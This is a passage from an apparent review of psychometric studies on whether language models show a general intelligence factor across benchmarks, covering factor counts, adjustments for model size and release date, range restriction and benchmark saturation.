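Later the same year, the preprint *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a much stronger factor. Ilić analyzed all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, starting with 60 subtests. Of these, 57 were sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from marketing to college mathematics. Guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, so Ilić kept only the subtests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more. That left 22 subtests, 19 of them from MMLU. The average correlation between them was 0.84, and one factor explained 85% of the total variance. One factor also explained 85% of the variance in a separate sample of 88 models on 10 language-understanding tests.

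On the larger sample, parallel analysis suggested retaining two factors, while the Kaiser rule and two other rules suggested one. Ilić chose one because the two factors correlated at 0.8 and the second explained less than 2% more of the variance. The second factor was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions.

Ilić and Gignac then found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. Part of the drop from 85% is probably due to a change in how the tests were grouped. The preprint counted eleven MMLU sections separately, while the later analysis combined them into three tests, on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous knowledge. Even these three correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another. Counting such similar tests separately increases the share of variance explained by any factor they have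 in common.

Following a standard theory of human intelligence, Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower abilities below the general factor: reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and the individual correlations suggest that the human categories don't fit these tests. Two tests built from MMLU's elementary mathematics section, one classed as reasoning and the other as mathematics, correlated at only 0.35, the lowest in the battery. HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test classed as reasoning, correlated at 0.95 with Winogrande, which was classed as reading.

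Measurement error explains some of the gap between the models' average correlation of 0.73 and the human figure of 0.45 to 0.50. Models' scores contain less error because models don't get tired and the median test had about 300 questions. Their median reliability (the share of score variance that is not measurement error) was 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at 0.75 to 0.80. If two tests are equally reliable, dividing their correlation by that reliability gives the correlation they would have without error. This correction raises the human figure to between about 0.56 and 0.67, but the models' figure only to 0.75. The models' battery was also narrower, with no spatial tests, so the remaining gap may still overstate the difference between models and humans.

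### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the shared dimensions to make forecasts. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families (sets of related models of different sizes, such as the three sizes of Llama 2). The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in these scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

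Families turn computing power into ability at different rates, so the amount of computation used in training does not predict well across families. Ruan and colleagues assumed that all families nevertheless share the same few dimensions of ability. Within a family, a model's first component score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its training computation. To predict performance on a new task, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the first three component scores:

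error ≈ h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's component scores. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, the weights β and the constant α are estimated from the data, and h accounts for the answers that even a very weak model gets right. Two models with the same component scores get the same prediction, regardless of model family or training compute.

In its main test, "Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than a small Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate even on tasks where other researchers had reported abilities appearing suddenly at a certain size. Predictions published in May 2024 were checked that September on 20 newly released models, again with good results. The paper also used a similar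 method to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from the scores of weaker models.

These forecasts could work only if stronger models' scores depended on the shared dimensions in much the same way as weaker models' scores did. Their success is some evidence against a sudden change in structure up to 2024. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the general factor, because the forecasts used all three components. Coding ability had a large weight in the predictions for agents, so a forecast based only on a model's general level would have left out useful information.

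### Eight factors in 44 tasks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found the most dimensions. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they named general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

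The number of factors comes from combining the Kaiser rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. The Kaiser rule does little to exclude noise in a table of this shape. A table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns would typically have 15 to 20 eigenvalues above 1. The 85% requirement also tends to add factors when the tasks are varied, because each unusual task adds variance that the existing factors don't explain.

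Some of the eight factors are only weakly related to their tasks. The highest loading on social and ethical judgement is 0.38, for a task of recognising toxic comments, so the factor explains only 14% of the variance in the task most closely tied to it. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and a ninth and tenth factor were redundant. All eight reappeared when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, but samples that each contain 70% of the same 60 models overlap heavily, so this test could miss factors that depend on the particular models chosen.

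The eight factors are also compatible with a strong general factor. Maimon and colleagues treated the factors as uncorrelated, and researchers usually rotate such factors so that each task loads mainly on one of them. Rotation redistributes the variance among the factors without changing the total. In the earlier example of two mathematics and two coding tests, the first component explains 62.5% of the variance and the second explains 32.5%, but after a 45-degree rotation each explains 47.5%. The mathematics tests then load at 0.96 on one component and 0.16 on the other, and the coding tests do the reverse. Mathematics and coding are still positively correlated in the data, but neither component looks general. Ilić's preprint does not use rotations of this kind because they make a general factor mathematically impossible to extract.

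### A table with three quarters of its cells empty

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses a much broader set of benchmarks and more recent models. It compiles scores published as of May 2026 for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, tool use, images, long documents and more. Every model had at least 15 scores and every benchmark at least eight, but only 2,604 scores were available, or 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

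Ordinary factor analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, so the researchers used matrix completion, a technique for filling in missing cells. It assumes that a few numbers per model and per benchmark determine all the scores. At rank 1, each model has one number, its strength, and each benchmark has one number, its weight. The predicted standardised score is their product, so a model with a strength of 1.5 should score 1.2 on a benchmark with a weight of 0.8. At rank 2, each model and benchmark has a second number, and the product of these second numbers is added to the first product. If the second numbers are −0.5 for the model and 0.6 for the benchmark, the prediction falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

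Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared ranks using Soft-Impute, which first fills the empty cells in the table of scores with guesses. It then finds the closest table of the chosen rank, copies that table's values into the empty cells, and repeats these two steps until the values stop changing. To test each rank, they hid some of the known scores, predicted them and measured the error. The error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks.

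The final predictor, BenchPress, uses a related method and had a median error of 4.6 points on hidden scores, compared with about 10 points for predicting each benchmark's average. In a more realistic test, it predicted the scores of 27 models, using for each one only five of its own scores and the scores of models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points. A few benchmark scores can therefore predict a model's other scores fairly closely, even when the model is newer than those in the rest of the data.

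They also analysed some small parts of the table that had no missing scores:

| Benchmarks | Models | First-component share | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

The first row is the most informative because the others have so few models. With six models and 13 benchmarks, the first component would explain roughly 40% of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. Developers also chose to publish these scores, which are on popular benchmarks, so they may not represent the other benchmarks in the table.

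In the completed table, all 133 benchmarks load on the first component in the same direction and with broadly similar weights. Frontier models are at one end and small or old models are at the other. The second component has long-document and coding benchmarks at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. It doesn't order models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5 on it. It may partly reflect age, because two of the five benchmarks at the mathematics end are contests from 2026, while the models at the coding end date from 2024 and 2025.

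### Why rank 2 does not mean two abilities

The best rank for prediction depends on how much data there is. A rank-2 fit estimates 434 numbers for the 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and a rank-3 fit estimates 651, from the same 2,604 scores or fewer. Eight known scores are too few to estimate many numbers for a benchmark. A third dimension could be real and still make predictions worse, if the errors in estimating it outweigh what it adds. Typical error is also insensitive to narrow abilities. If a separate ability affected only four of the 133 benchmarks, ignoring it would hardly change the median error.

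The selected rank also varied with the method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested two other completion methods that could select rank 1, 2, 3 or 5. One selected rank 1 and the other selected 3 or 5, although both predicted less accurately than the rank-2 methods. BenchPress uses more than two numbers to describe each model, because it adds a rank-2 correction to the model's average standardised score.

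A single ability can produce a second dimension if scores don't rise linearly with it. Suppose one ability determines the scores on an easy and a hard benchmark. Three models evenly spaced in ability might score 50, 88 and 98 on the easy benchmark and 2, 12 and 50 on the hard one. The first step in ability adds 38 points on the easy benchmark and 10 on the hard one, while the second adds 10 and 38. A rank-1 fit can't reproduce these scores, because it requires the steps on the two benchmarks to be in the same proportion.

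To reduce this problem, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the analysis with logits, which stretch out the scores near 0 and 100. On that scale, the steps in this example are equal. Rank 2 still predicted best, so this simple kind of curvature probably isn't the whole explanation. But logits don't straighten the scores on multiple-choice tests, where the weakest models get about a quarter of the answers right by guessing.

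The evidence against a single dimension is weaker for the newest models. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out the 17 most recent models together, rank 2 still gave the lowest error with logits. With raw scores, the error barely changed from rank 1 to rank 3, and the confidence intervals overlapped. In August 2026, they updated their table to 129 models and 253 benchmarks. BenchPress again predicted well, but they kept its rank fixed at 2, so the update didn't retest the number of dimensions.

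### Why the counts run from one to eight

Krakauer, Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) each kept a single dimension. In an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, the first component explained about half of the variance, less than in Krakauer's or Zhu's analysis.

| Study | Models | Tests | Basis for the number of dimensions | Dimensions | Share of variance |
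|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17% (factors) |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Several rules, which disagreed | 1 | 85% (factor) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general, 1 group | 66% (general factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Accuracy of predictions | 3 | Nearly 80% (first component) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule and 85% of variance | 8 | At least 85% (all eight factors) |
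| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Error on hidden scores | 2 | 78% to 90% (first component, small complete tables) |
| Krakauer; Zhu; *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 19; 96; 156 | 5; 12; 10 | Kaiser rule or parallel analysis | 1 in each | 90%; 79.4% (first components); 75% (factor) |

The 85% in the second row is often attributed to the wrong study. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, for example, attribute it to the study of 591 models, where the general factor explained 66%.

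Studies differ in how many dimensions they find partly because they use different rules for keeping them. If every study had added dimensions until they explained 85% of the variance, as Maimon and colleagues did, Ilić's preprint would still have one dimension. Ruan and colleagues would have two or three, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos would have one dimension in three of their four complete tables and two in the other. The rules also serve different purposes, since parallel analysis identifies the dimensions that stand out from noise, while a variance threshold determines how many are needed to summarise the scores.

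The percentages aren't directly comparable either, since some describe factors and others components. But the average correlation sets a minimum for the first component. With K tests and an average correlation of r, the first eigenvalue is at least 1 + (K − 1)r, because an equally weighted total of the tests already has that much variance. The first component therefore explains at least 58% of the variance in Burnell and colleagues' data and at least 75% in Ilić and Gignac's. So although the largest of Burnell's factors explains only 33%, the first component in the same data is about as large as the typical one in people, which explains 40 to 60%.

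The breadth of the test battery also matters, because a study can only find group factors for abilities that at least two or three of its tests share. Burnell and colleagues included a group of text-prediction tests, which formed their own factor. No other study in the table relied on such a group. Maimon and colleagues combined tests on summaries, legal questions, toxic comments and grammar. Ilić's preprint mostly used sections of a single exam, all in the same format, so it had little chance of finding a second factor.

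Finally, the studies differ in how widely their models vary. Ilić's preprint covered models with 1 million to 180 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In such a sample, the gap between very weak and very strong models can account for most of the variation in scores on every test. Suppose half the models are small and half are large, and the tests don't correlate at all within either half. If the large models average four within-half standard deviations higher than the small ones on every test, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.8 across the full sample.

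## How much of the factor is newer and larger models being better at everything?

The weak models in these samples are usually older or smaller than the strong ones. Developers have raised scores on almost every benchmark each year, so a table that pools several years of models will show strong correlations even between unrelated abilities.

Suppose developers release four models a year and test them on translation and chess puzzles. The table gives each model's translation score and then its chess score.

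| Year | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25, 25 | 25, 35 | 35, 25 | 35, 35 |
| 2024 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| 2025 | 65, 65 | 65, 75 | 75, 65 | 75, 75 |

Within each year, the correlation between the two skills is exactly 0. Across all twelve models it is 0.91, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. The skills correlate only because both improved over the same period, and they could have improved for separate reasons, such as more foreign-language text and more chess games in the training data.

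Date adjustment removes this effect. The analyst predicts each benchmark's scores from release date, subtracts the predictions and correlates what is left. In the example, every model is left with −5 or +5 on each skill, and the correlation drops to 0. More generally, if two benchmarks correlate with each other at r, and with release date at a and b, the correlation after a linear adjustment is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

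In the example, a and b are both 0.956, so their product is 0.91, the same as r, and no correlation remains after the adjustment. If neither benchmark were related to date, the adjustment would leave r unchanged. The same formula works for model size, which can create correlations in the same way among models released at the same time.

### Removing model size from 4,395 models

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adjusted for model size on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The sample was 4,395 open models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, with scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.11, for judging statements about sport and working out who is lying, to 0.93, for two tasks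 about recalling the attributes of listed objects.

Kearns fitted a scaling law, which describes how performance improves as models grow, to each task. Each fitted curve is S-shaped, starting at the score expected from guessing and rising with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted the fitted curves, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

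Differences in size account for part of the general factor, but the correlation that remains is about as high as the typical 0.45 to 0.50 between tests in people. A better measure of scale than parameter count might remove more of the correlation, because models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they were trained on.

Kearns went on to build a "structured capabilities model", which includes size instead of subtracting it. In this model, size influences several unobserved capabilities, and the capabilities in turn influence the task scores, with some error at each step. Kearns first transformed the scores to

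log((score − guessing rate) / (1 − score))

On a task with two options, where guessing gets 50%, a score of 55% becomes −2.2, 75% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 2.2. This conversion straightens the S-shaped curves, so ordinary linear methods work on them.

An ordinary factor analysis of the untransformed scores gave one dominant factor that explained 72% of the common variance. In the structured model, which used transformed scores and included model size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an illusion and only a proxy for model size. But when Kearns fitted a version with transformed scores and no information about size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, so almost all of the change came from transforming the scores rather than from including size.

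The even split doesn't rule out a general factor either. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, so a general factor could underlie them, as it could the three correlated factors in Burnell and colleagues' study. Model size also still explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in Kearns's three largest factors.

To test the structured model's predictions, Kearns held out one task at a time and estimated the language models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to estimate how performance on it depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error on the transformed scale was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the principal components that Ruan and colleagues use, and 3.561 for size alone.

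The difference between the first two is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task about sequences of events. The much larger error for size alone is more informative, because it shows that a model's scores on other tasks contain a lot of information about its score on a new task that its size does not.

### Who made the model matters too

Factors other than size can also raise or lower a model's scores together. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, using all six of its benchmarks. They tested six explanations for which questions models tend to get right together. They preferred the one with a general factor for all the questions and a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark. Explanations without a general factor either fitted the data worse or predicted held-out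 answers worse.

This is good evidence that the benchmarks share something, but it may exaggerate how much. Hardy and colleagues note that statistical models of this form tend to overestimate the general factor in human data, and nobody has checked whether they do the same for language models. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions between benchmarks, the more flexible versions of the statistical model still fitted well, so the benchmark names only partly describe which questions belong together.

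They also divided the variance in benchmark scores among its sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for the largest share, 43%, but these don't affect how models rank. Who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, its architecture for 4%, and its type of tuning for 2%. In a separate calculation, they linked about 40% of the variance to model size.

The contributor label combines many things that the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data, computing power and tuning methods. A contributor with good data may produce models that do well on every benchmark, which would strengthen the general factor. Contributors can also have different priorities, which could add a separate dimension.

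A modified copy of a model also inherits much of the original's strength or weakness. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* therefore treats the base model as a common cause of benchmark scores and controls for it before looking for links between abilities.

Hardy and colleagues estimated the effect of size while controlling for contributor and type of tuning. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, but changed five of the six benchmark-specific factors by no more than 0.13. The sixth, for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, rose by 0.52. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also separated the effects of size and release time, and found that further training does not remove larger models' advantage on MMLU-Pro. Larger models thus have an extra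 advantage in knowledge, but otherwise size mostly affects what the benchmarks have in common.

These controls changed the top of the ranking much more than the rest. The ranking by the adjusted general factor correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The order of the best models on this leaderboard therefore depends heavily on how the analyst accounts for contributors and tuning.

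### Removing release date from frontier models

Developers of frontier models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The scores come from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests every model itself under the same conditions. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations on 6 July 2026, and Zhu kept the 421 that had scores on at least eight of the twelve benchmarks. Artificial Analysis had run three of the newer benchmarks on only about 110 to 120 configurations, so just 96 had scores on all twelve.

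Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively in these 96 configurations. The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of total variance. Release date explained about half of the variance in the first of Zhu's three factors (50.5% with an S-shaped curve and 47.7% with a straight line).

After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 points (a rise in the share) to +32.7, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with the loss of more than two fifths of the original share.

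Zhu predicted a drop of at least 15 points before collecting the data and reported that the prediction failed. Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, taking the difference between 72% and 41% as the effect of removing model size, and later corrected the error.

Two smaller samples gave somewhat larger drops. In a sample of 89 models with one configuration each, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. Among 58 models with known training computation, adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. The second drop can be smaller even though that adjustment removes more variance, because the share compares the first factor with the other two and can rise if they lose proportionally more. The share does not directly measure how strongly the benchmarks correlate.

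By a rough calculation, adjusting for date would lower the average correlation from 0.79 to about 0.66. This assumes that date affected the benchmarks only through the general factor and explained 47.7% of its variance. Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment.

### Do tests of paid work measure something else?

Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work: professional tasks in GDPval, command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, and customer service with software tools in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis kept only the general factor. If these four measured a separate economic ability, they should also have formed a group factor.

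When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a harder set of command-line tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of factual knowledge loaded on it at 0.69. The factor also correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two. This is weak evidence for a distinct economic ability, especially since the loadings are imprecise with only 96 configurations.

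In a second test, Zhu checked whether several factors predict a benchmark's scores better than a single overall score does. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their average or three factors. To keep the test fair, Zhu estimated the factors from one part of the sample and made the predictions for another part.

With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the economic scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. The squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The gain was similar on the other eight benchmarks (0.048 on average), so the additional information is not specific to the economic ones.

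The result reversed when Zhu used two methods based on decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting models into groups. Using three factors raised their squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. Trees approximate a straight-line relationship with a series of steps, which is difficult with so few models. They also predicted worse than ridge regression even when using the average. The linear result is therefore more credible, but the advantage of three factors is small and depends on the method.

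The two tests can disagree because parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if it stands out clearly from noise, while a weaker pattern can still improve predictions slightly. So the benchmarks probably share more than one dimension, though a single score captures most of what they have in common.

### Should size and date be removed at all?

Release date is a proxy for better data, better algorithms and more computation, which may improve a single ability that helps with everything. If so, adjusting for date removes part of the ability the analyst wants to measure. Zhu accepts this and describes the date-related component as containing real progress.

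Children's test scores pose the same problem. If a sample includes children from 6 to 16, the older ones will do better on nearly every test, so the correlations between tests will be very high. IQ tests avoid this by comparing each child only with others the same age. That adjustment is right for comparing classmates, but it removes the real difference in ability between 6-year-olds and 16-year-olds.

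Kearns's description of the general factor as a stand-in for size has a similar weakness. Size could be a cause of general ability, just as good nutrition is a cause of height, and general ability would still be real. Size also explained only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor in Kearns's own analysis. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of about 0.6 between parameter count and their general factor, so size explained about 36% of its variance.

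*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes an experiment that gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it, because some models have seen more material like a given benchmark than others. This made the scores more one-dimensional, with the first component explaining 86% of the variance across all models and 93% within a single family. Even before this training, the first component correlated with the compute used in pretraining. These results are consistent with scale producing a general advantage that uneven preparation partly hides.

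But this does not show that scale improves a single ability. More computation could also produce the same correlations by improving many separate abilities at once. The correlation of 0.91 in the translation and chess example would be the same if a single skill produced both scores. The unadjusted correlations reflect every difference between old and new models, while the adjusted correlations show whether models of similar age or size still differ in some general way.

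### What remains after adjustment

Models still differ in general capability after adjusting for size or date. Adjusting for size lowered Kearns's average correlation by a quarter, and adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share in Zhu's main sample by a fifth. Both figures are rough estimates of how much of the factor comes from the shared trend, because Zhu's interval is wide and both adjustments use imperfect measures of progress. But after each adjustment, the correlations were still mostly positive and the first dimension was still large.

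In Zhu's predictions, a model's release date and scale explained 45.9% of the variance in its scores on the economic benchmarks, while its average score on the other benchmarks explained 77.1%. The average could not have predicted the scores so much better if the benchmarks shared only a trend in date and scale.

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) tested how often different kinds of information correctly identify the better of two systems on a benchmark, where chance is 50%. Picking the newer system was right 64% of the time. In a separate test on 44 systems released after June 2026, predictions based on scores on other benchmarks were right 83% of the time.

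The two percentages come from different sets of systems, so the gap between them is only approximate. The 44 systems all came out within about six months, so a long-term trend can explain little of the 83%. But they differ in size and cost, and a small, cheap model usually scores lower than a large one on most benchmarks, even if both came out in the same week.

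## Can the factor appear to weaken when nothing has changed?

Besides being more capable, frontier models resemble one another more closely than models in general do. They also get nearly everything right on many older benchmarks, so developers test them on newer ones. Each of these differences can lower the correlations between benchmarks, even if every benchmark depends on general ability exactly as before. Other features of the data raise the correlations, and one table of scores can contain errors in both directions.

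### A narrower group has weaker correlations

Suppose a single factor, g, is all that a set of tests has in common, and it explains a proportion c of the variance in each test. A model's standardised score on a test is then

√c × g + √(1 − c) × u

where u is the model's strength on that test alone. In the full population, g and u each have a variance of 1, and each test's u is unrelated to g and to every other test's u. Two tests vary together only through g, so their covariance (the average product of their deviations from the mean) is c. Each test has a variance of 1, so the correlation is also c.

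Now select a group that keeps only a fraction v of the variance in g, while u varies as much as before. The covariance falls to cv. The variance of each test falls too, but only to cv + 1 − c, because the part that comes from u stays the same. The correlation in the selected group is therefore

cv / (cv + 1 − c)

With c = 0.8 and v = 0.25, this is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. The correlations have dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, and the first component's share of variance on four tests from 85% to 62.5%. Yet a one-unit rise in g still adds 0.89 (the square root of 0.8) to every score, as it did in the full population. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real models.

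A drop this large doesn't require extreme selection. If g follows a normal distribution, its variance in the top quarter of the population is about 24% of its variance in the whole population, and the correlation falls to 0.49. In the top tenth, the correlation falls to 0.40.

The bottom quarter of a normal distribution is as narrow as the top quarter, so the correlation there would also be 0.49. Range restriction therefore makes the factor look weaker in a frontier group than in the whole population, but not weaker than in an equally narrow group of weak models. However, the abilities of language models may not be distributed symmetrically. If a few companies release frontier models of similar ability while the weaker group ranges from tiny models to last year's best, the frontier group will have lower correlations.

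An analyst can estimate how large a fall to expect. If s² is the variance of a test in the selected group, measured on the full population's scale, the expected correlation in that group is 1 − (1 − c) / s². In the example s² is 0.4, which gives 0.5 again. A correlation of 0.3 in the selected group would need further explanation.

### Choosing the top models by their average score

The formula assumes that the analyst selects models on g itself, which nobody can observe. Analysts usually pick the top models by an average or an overall index instead, and this lowers the correlations further. A model can reach the top through exceptional mathematics or coding. Among models with nearly the same average, one that is better at mathematics has to be worse at something else.

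For four equally correlated tests with normally distributed scores, selecting on the average shrinks the variance of the average but leaves the differences between a model's own scores untouched. This gives the following correlations:

| Correlation in full population | Top quarter by g | Top quarter by average score | Top tenth by average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
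| 0 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.26 |

Unrelated abilities become negatively correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 disappears. The effect is smaller when the tests already correlate strongly, as most benchmarks do.

In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, Korneev and colleagues produced the same effect with simulated people. They generated scores on four tests for 17,000 people, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.66 within two pairs of tests and about 0.57 across the pairs. They then kept only the 12,218 people whose score on the first component was below a cutoff. The correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.48 within the pairs and to 0.33 across them, although the simulation contained no differentiation. Removing an equal part of the bottom of the distribution instead of the top would have lowered the correlations in the same way, because a normal distribution is symmetrical.

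An analyst can avoid much of this by using a benchmark left out of the analysis to choose the strong group, as Facon did with his French subtests. Range restriction remains, because the group still varies less in ability than the population.

### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance would produce. They converted the result, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top models tie and approaches 0 as their scores separate. The index was at least 0.7 on 29 benchmarks, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. On 14 of these it was at least 0.9.

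The count of 29 depends on an unusual way of calculating error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its real number of questions. A benchmark with 10,000 questions therefore counts as highly saturated if the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, although that gap is about six standard errors when calculated with all 10,000 questions. When they used the real numbers of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

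A benchmark can also have a high index value when scores are low, for example if the top five models all get 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation instead of saturation. The distinction matters little for correlations among frontier models, because the benchmark hardly separates them in either case.

Replacing old benchmarks with recent ones does not reliably avoid saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

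Saturation lowers observed correlations because chance errors make up more of the remaining differences between models. Take two benchmarks of 400 questions each, on which models' true scores correlate at 0.9. Suppose the models average 70% and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Chance in which questions are on the test adds an error of about 2.3 points, which lowers the observed correlation to about 0.86. Later, a stronger group averages 97%, and its true scores still correlate at 0.9 but have a standard deviation of only half a point. The error is now about 0.85 points, larger than the spread in true scores, and the observed correlation is about 0.23.

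Wrongly labelled questions make this worse. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that they can keep scores from reaching 100%, so a model at 98% may have no real errors left to correct. The last points then depend on quirks that other benchmarks don't share.

### Changing the tests between periods

Suppose the 2023 battery contained four similar exams, with every pair correlating at 0.9, and the 2026 battery contains tests of mathematics, coding, web search and long documents, with every pair correlating at 0.5. The first component's share of the variance drops from 92.5% to 62.5%. The same drop could appear if the analyst gave both batteries to the same models on the same day.

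*The dependability of general-factor loadings* examined how much the choice of battery matters in people by placing tests taken by a large sample of young adults in many different batteries and extracting the general factor from each. The characteristics of the tests themselves accounted for the largest part of the variation in loadings, more than the other tests in the battery or the method of extraction. This suggests that individual loadings are fairly dependable, but it also means that replacing high-loading tests with low-loading ones will lower the general factor's share of the variance. A comparison over time therefore needs a core of benchmarks that every model has taken, but the older benchmarks in that core are the most likely to saturate.

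### What can make the factor look too strong

Leaderboards often list one model several times, at different reasoning or effort settings. If a model scores 40, 50 and 60 on every benchmark at low, medium and high effort, the benchmarks correlate perfectly across its three rows. Those rows add to the general factor, but they reflect how long one model was allowed to work, not how models differ.

In Zhu's data, keeping one row per model removed only seven of the 96 rows but raised the first factor's share of common variance by almost 16 percentage points. This suggests that the share from a three-factor solution is too unstable to detect a modest change at the frontier, though it is little evidence about the effect of repeated settings in general.

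Effort also affects some benchmarks much more than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how scores rise as models get a larger budget of tokens, the pieces of text they read and write. All six models stopped improving noticeably within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, but were still improving at 10 million on Terminal-Bench. If developers publish scores at different budgets, the differences in budget will change Terminal-Bench scores but barely affect HealthBench scores, which weakens the correlation between the two. Inconsistent settings can therefore make the factor appear either stronger or weaker.

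Tests that are too hard can make the factor appear stronger by hiding the uneven abilities of weak models. Suppose two weak models score 0 on both mathematics and coding, while one strong model scores 60 on mathematics and 40 on coding, and another scores the reverse. The correlation across the four is 0.85. If the tests could measure differences between the weak models as large as those between the strong ones, with the same distance between the two groups, the correlation would be 0.72. If all the models are weak, tests that are too hard make the factor appear weaker instead, because nearly all the remaining differences in scores are due to chance.

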